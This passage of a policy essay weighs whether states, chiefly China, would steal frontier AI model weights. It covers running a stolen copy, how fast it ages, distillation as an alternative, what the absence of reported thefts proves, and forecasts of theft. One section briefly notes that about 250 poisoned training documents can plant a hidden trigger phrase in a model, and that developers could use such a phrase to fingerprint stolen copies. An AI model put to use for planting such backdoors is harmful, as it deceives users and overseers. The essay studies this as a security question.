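Frontier models may eventually shrink, which would make them easier to steal. In *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects them to get larger until early 2027 and then shrink as AI-driven research makes them more efficient.

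None of this protects training methods. Dean compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of important secrets and says the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth. The ratio is actually two billion, which strengthens Dean's point.

### Running the stolen copy

The thief would then need chips with enough memory. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes, so two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them, and running the model would take more memory. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would fit on seven. Export controls won't keep an intelligence service from getting that many. Lohn, a colleague of Toner's, testified to a congressional commission that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

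Serving millions of customers takes far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Stolen weights would spare such companies the cost of training the model but leave them just as short of chips to run it. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee similarly doubts that a state like Russia could sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI could.

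The thief also needs serving software, which splits the work among the chips and uses the weights to produce answers. Free programs do this for openly released models, and engineers could adapt one after working out the stolen model's architecture. Adapting it would take longer if the developer had built the model for unusual chips, such as Google's TPUs. An encrypted copy of the weights would be useless without the key.

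All this takes a small team of skilled engineers, which a government capable of the theft could probably assemble. The chipmaker Fujian Jinhua faced a much harder problem when it lost its foreign machines and engineers.

Lohn thinks even that kind of obstacle may shrink. Much of the knowledge needed to keep a complicated factory running exists only in its engineers' heads. Companies are now writing more of it down so that AI agents can use it, and a hacker could steal those records along with the blueprints.

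### How quickly a stolen model ages

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A Chinese developer that stole an American model on its release day would therefore have a model of that quality seven months sooner, on average, than it otherwise would.

The best models that anyone can download were even closer, trailing the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A thief who spent two months copying a model and getting it to run would have about two months to use it before a roughly equal model was free to download.

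Test scores suggest a narrow lead too. Stanford University's yearly AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Moonshot's published results show Kimi K3 beating Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01. Companies choose which results to publish, so these comparisons probably overstate Kimi's performance.

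But the model most worth stealing may be one the company hasn't released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, describes these internal models as the real risk. Banerjee gives the example of one that makes AI research five times faster. A thief who used it for six months could in principle do two and a half years' worth of research. A thief short of chips would gain much less, because experiments need chips as well as ideas.

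Whether a stolen model's age matters also depends on what the thief wants it for. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, said that a stolen model might put its thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate looks too high for China in 2026, but it could be right for a country with no AI industry. Nevo worried more about misuse. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

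### Why China might not bother

Beijing has let Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* argues that the government could have stopped these releases, so it must not have seen them as an unacceptable risk. Officials who treated every frontier model as a strategic weapon would probably not have allowed them, though Beijing could still want a much stronger American model.

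Lohn describes China's incentives to steal American AI as "mixed" and says they were limited until recently. American companies race to build the most capable system, while Chinese companies try to get cheap, good-enough models to as many users as possible. China blocks American chatbots and has discouraged its companies from buying American chips, even when the US government allowed the sales. Its leaders may not want to depend on technology designed by a rival.

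They also have reason to distrust a stolen copy. Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that changes the model's behaviour. Banerjee suggests that a developer could recognise its own model by typing the secret phrase into a suspicious new chatbot. A state that wanted to hide the theft would have to keep the model away from the public and would lose most of the commercial benefit.

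A company that only wants to improve its products can use distillation instead of stealing weights. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics test. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold, which is about how far behind the Chinese companies are.

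CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model and published the result, others can also benefit by distilling from that copy, without using false accounts. Because the American company's chips produced the original answers, the Chinese companies can save their own chips for other work.

Still, a customer can distil only a model that it can query. Lohn notes that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Anthropic also held a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which an intelligence service could use for attacks before anyone fixed them. If American developers keep more of their best models to themselves, distillation will become a poorer substitute for theft.

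### What the absence of a report proves

No government or AI company has confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. How reassuring this is depends on how often such a theft would become public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and that 80 percent of such thefts go unreported. Out of 100 worlds that fit these assumptions, 30 have had a theft, and in 24 of those nobody reports it. The other 70 have had no theft. So there is no report in 94 worlds, and a theft has happened in 24 of them, or about 26 percent. Hearing of no theft therefore lowers the estimate by only about four points.

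Other invented inputs give different answers:

| Chance of a theft before considering the silence | If half of thefts stay unreported | If 80 percent do | If 95 percent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 8 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 18 percent | 26 percent | 29 percent |
| 60 percent | 43 percent | 55 percent | 59 percent |

In the two right-hand columns, the starting guess affects the result far more than the lack of reported thefts does. The true share of unreported thefts is unknown, but it must be higher for recent thefts because discovery takes time.

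Public silence about thefts also cannot make a theft more likely than it seemed at the start, though some people write as if it could. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, assumed in 2024 that American AI companies were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. If so, Chinese developers have had every American method for years but have never taken the lead. A shortage of chips could explain that, so the assumption may be true, but nobody has offered public evidence for it.

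Other writers make more limited claims. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks Chinese intelligence is "very likely" targeting American AI companies. This is easy to believe, since Chinese hackers have targeted Google and Microsoft, but a company can be a target without losing its weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a national AI programme would need, goes further and says powers besides China have likely broken into these companies too. But an intruder who reached a company's email might never reach the servers that hold a model.

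### Forecasts of a theft

The best-known argument that states will steal weights is in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner conceded that a stolen GPT-4 would not have done much for China. He thought the danger would come later, when a model could do AI research itself. A country that stole such a model could run many copies of it to build a better one, and the American lead would disappear. Aschenbrenner expected every intelligence agency to make AI its top priority once governments understood this.

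A security expert told Aschenbrenner that if China made stealing the weights its first priority, it would probably succeed, even against a private company that had done everything it could to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project would reduce China's chance of success below ten percent. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but it fits RAND's finding that companies could not yet protect weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

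The main weakness in the argument is that China may not have enough chips. If it has a tenth of the computing power, it can run far fewer artificial researchers and give them fewer experiments to do. Aschenbrenner replies that China may be able to build data centres faster than the United States. China could also do harm without winning the race, because American companies might skip safety work to stay ahead of a close rival.

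Aschenbrenner also predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, but the prediction is hard to check. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, but this doesn't prove a leak, because knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough to reproduce it. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

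In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month. That would be quick compared with the seven cases, though American intelligence agencies may well be watching for such a theft. The forecast describes one possible future and doesn't give the theft a probability.

Dean polled security professionals anonymously at workshops on AI security and reports a "strong consensus" that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The respondents know the subject, but people who attend such workshops are probably more worried than their colleagues.

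Dean also assumes that half a percent of the employees who know a leading company's most important secrets are passing them to China, roughly the share of spies among the top people on the Manhattan Project. In the forecast, this rises to 1 percent in 2026, or 20 of the about 2,000 such employees at one company. No published case comes close to this, but published cases don't include spies who haven't been caught. The Manhattan Project is also a single example, and many of its spies believed in the Soviet cause.

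Amateur forecasters on Metaculus, the site behind *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, gave a median estimate of 65 percent that someone would steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030. Only six people had answered, and the question counted a careless leak by a customer's employee as much as a Chinese operation, so the estimate is almost no help in judging the risk of theft by states.

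RAND's researchers have mostly studied how a theft could happen and how to stop it, rather than how likely a state is to try. In their 2026 study on protecting training methods, Brass-Gershovich, Nevo and colleagues leave developers to decide which methods are worth the expense, and warn that some of the protection could take years to prepare. In a talk from the research group Palisade, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the speaker is pessimistic about current security but hopeful that the problem can be solved, because they think securing weights, unlike making AI systems safe, needs no new fundamental science.

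### Would a state choose an easier way?

Most of these writers agree that a determined state could probably steal the weights. They disagree about whether a state will think the weights are worth a top-priority operation when it has cheaper ways to catch up.

Recruitment is one of them. Toner notes that researchers take training methods with them when they change jobs. A recruit can also explain why a method works and help invent the next one, which model weights can't do. Even Aschenbrenner thought leaked methods were the most likely way for China to keep up. Lohn describes programmes that offer researchers money to return to China and an operation that pressures people abroad.

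But recruitment is difficult. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, according to Epoch AI. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A country can also do its own research. Toner warns against assuming that Chinese progress comes only from theft, because Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative". DeepSeek invented training techniques that save computing power, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips encourages companies to risk trying such techniques. But Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies can out-invent American developers who have ten times the computing power for experiments and can copy whatever the Chinese companies publish.

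Banerjee raises another reason for a state to hold back. A company that discovered a theft would tighten its security, so the thief might get only one chance and would want to save it for a model worth the trouble. This would explain why nobody has yet reported a theft, and it would make one more likely later. Banerjee isn't sure there would be only one chance, because security is so difficult. The Microsoft case supports that doubt, since the Russian hackers kept attacking after the company had found them.

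A government may still steal model weights when cheaper routes exist, because it can use several routes at once and different parts of it want different things. A chatbot company may be satisfied with distilled answers and a few good hires, but a hacking unit looking for flaws in American networks needs the strongest model it can get, preferably one it can use without the developer watching.

The value of a stolen model also depends on the size of the American lead. In 2026 Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, said the gap between the two countries' models might be widening. If it is, a stolen model would save China more than seven months. But if the gap is widening because China is short of chips, China would also have fewer chips to run the stolen model on.
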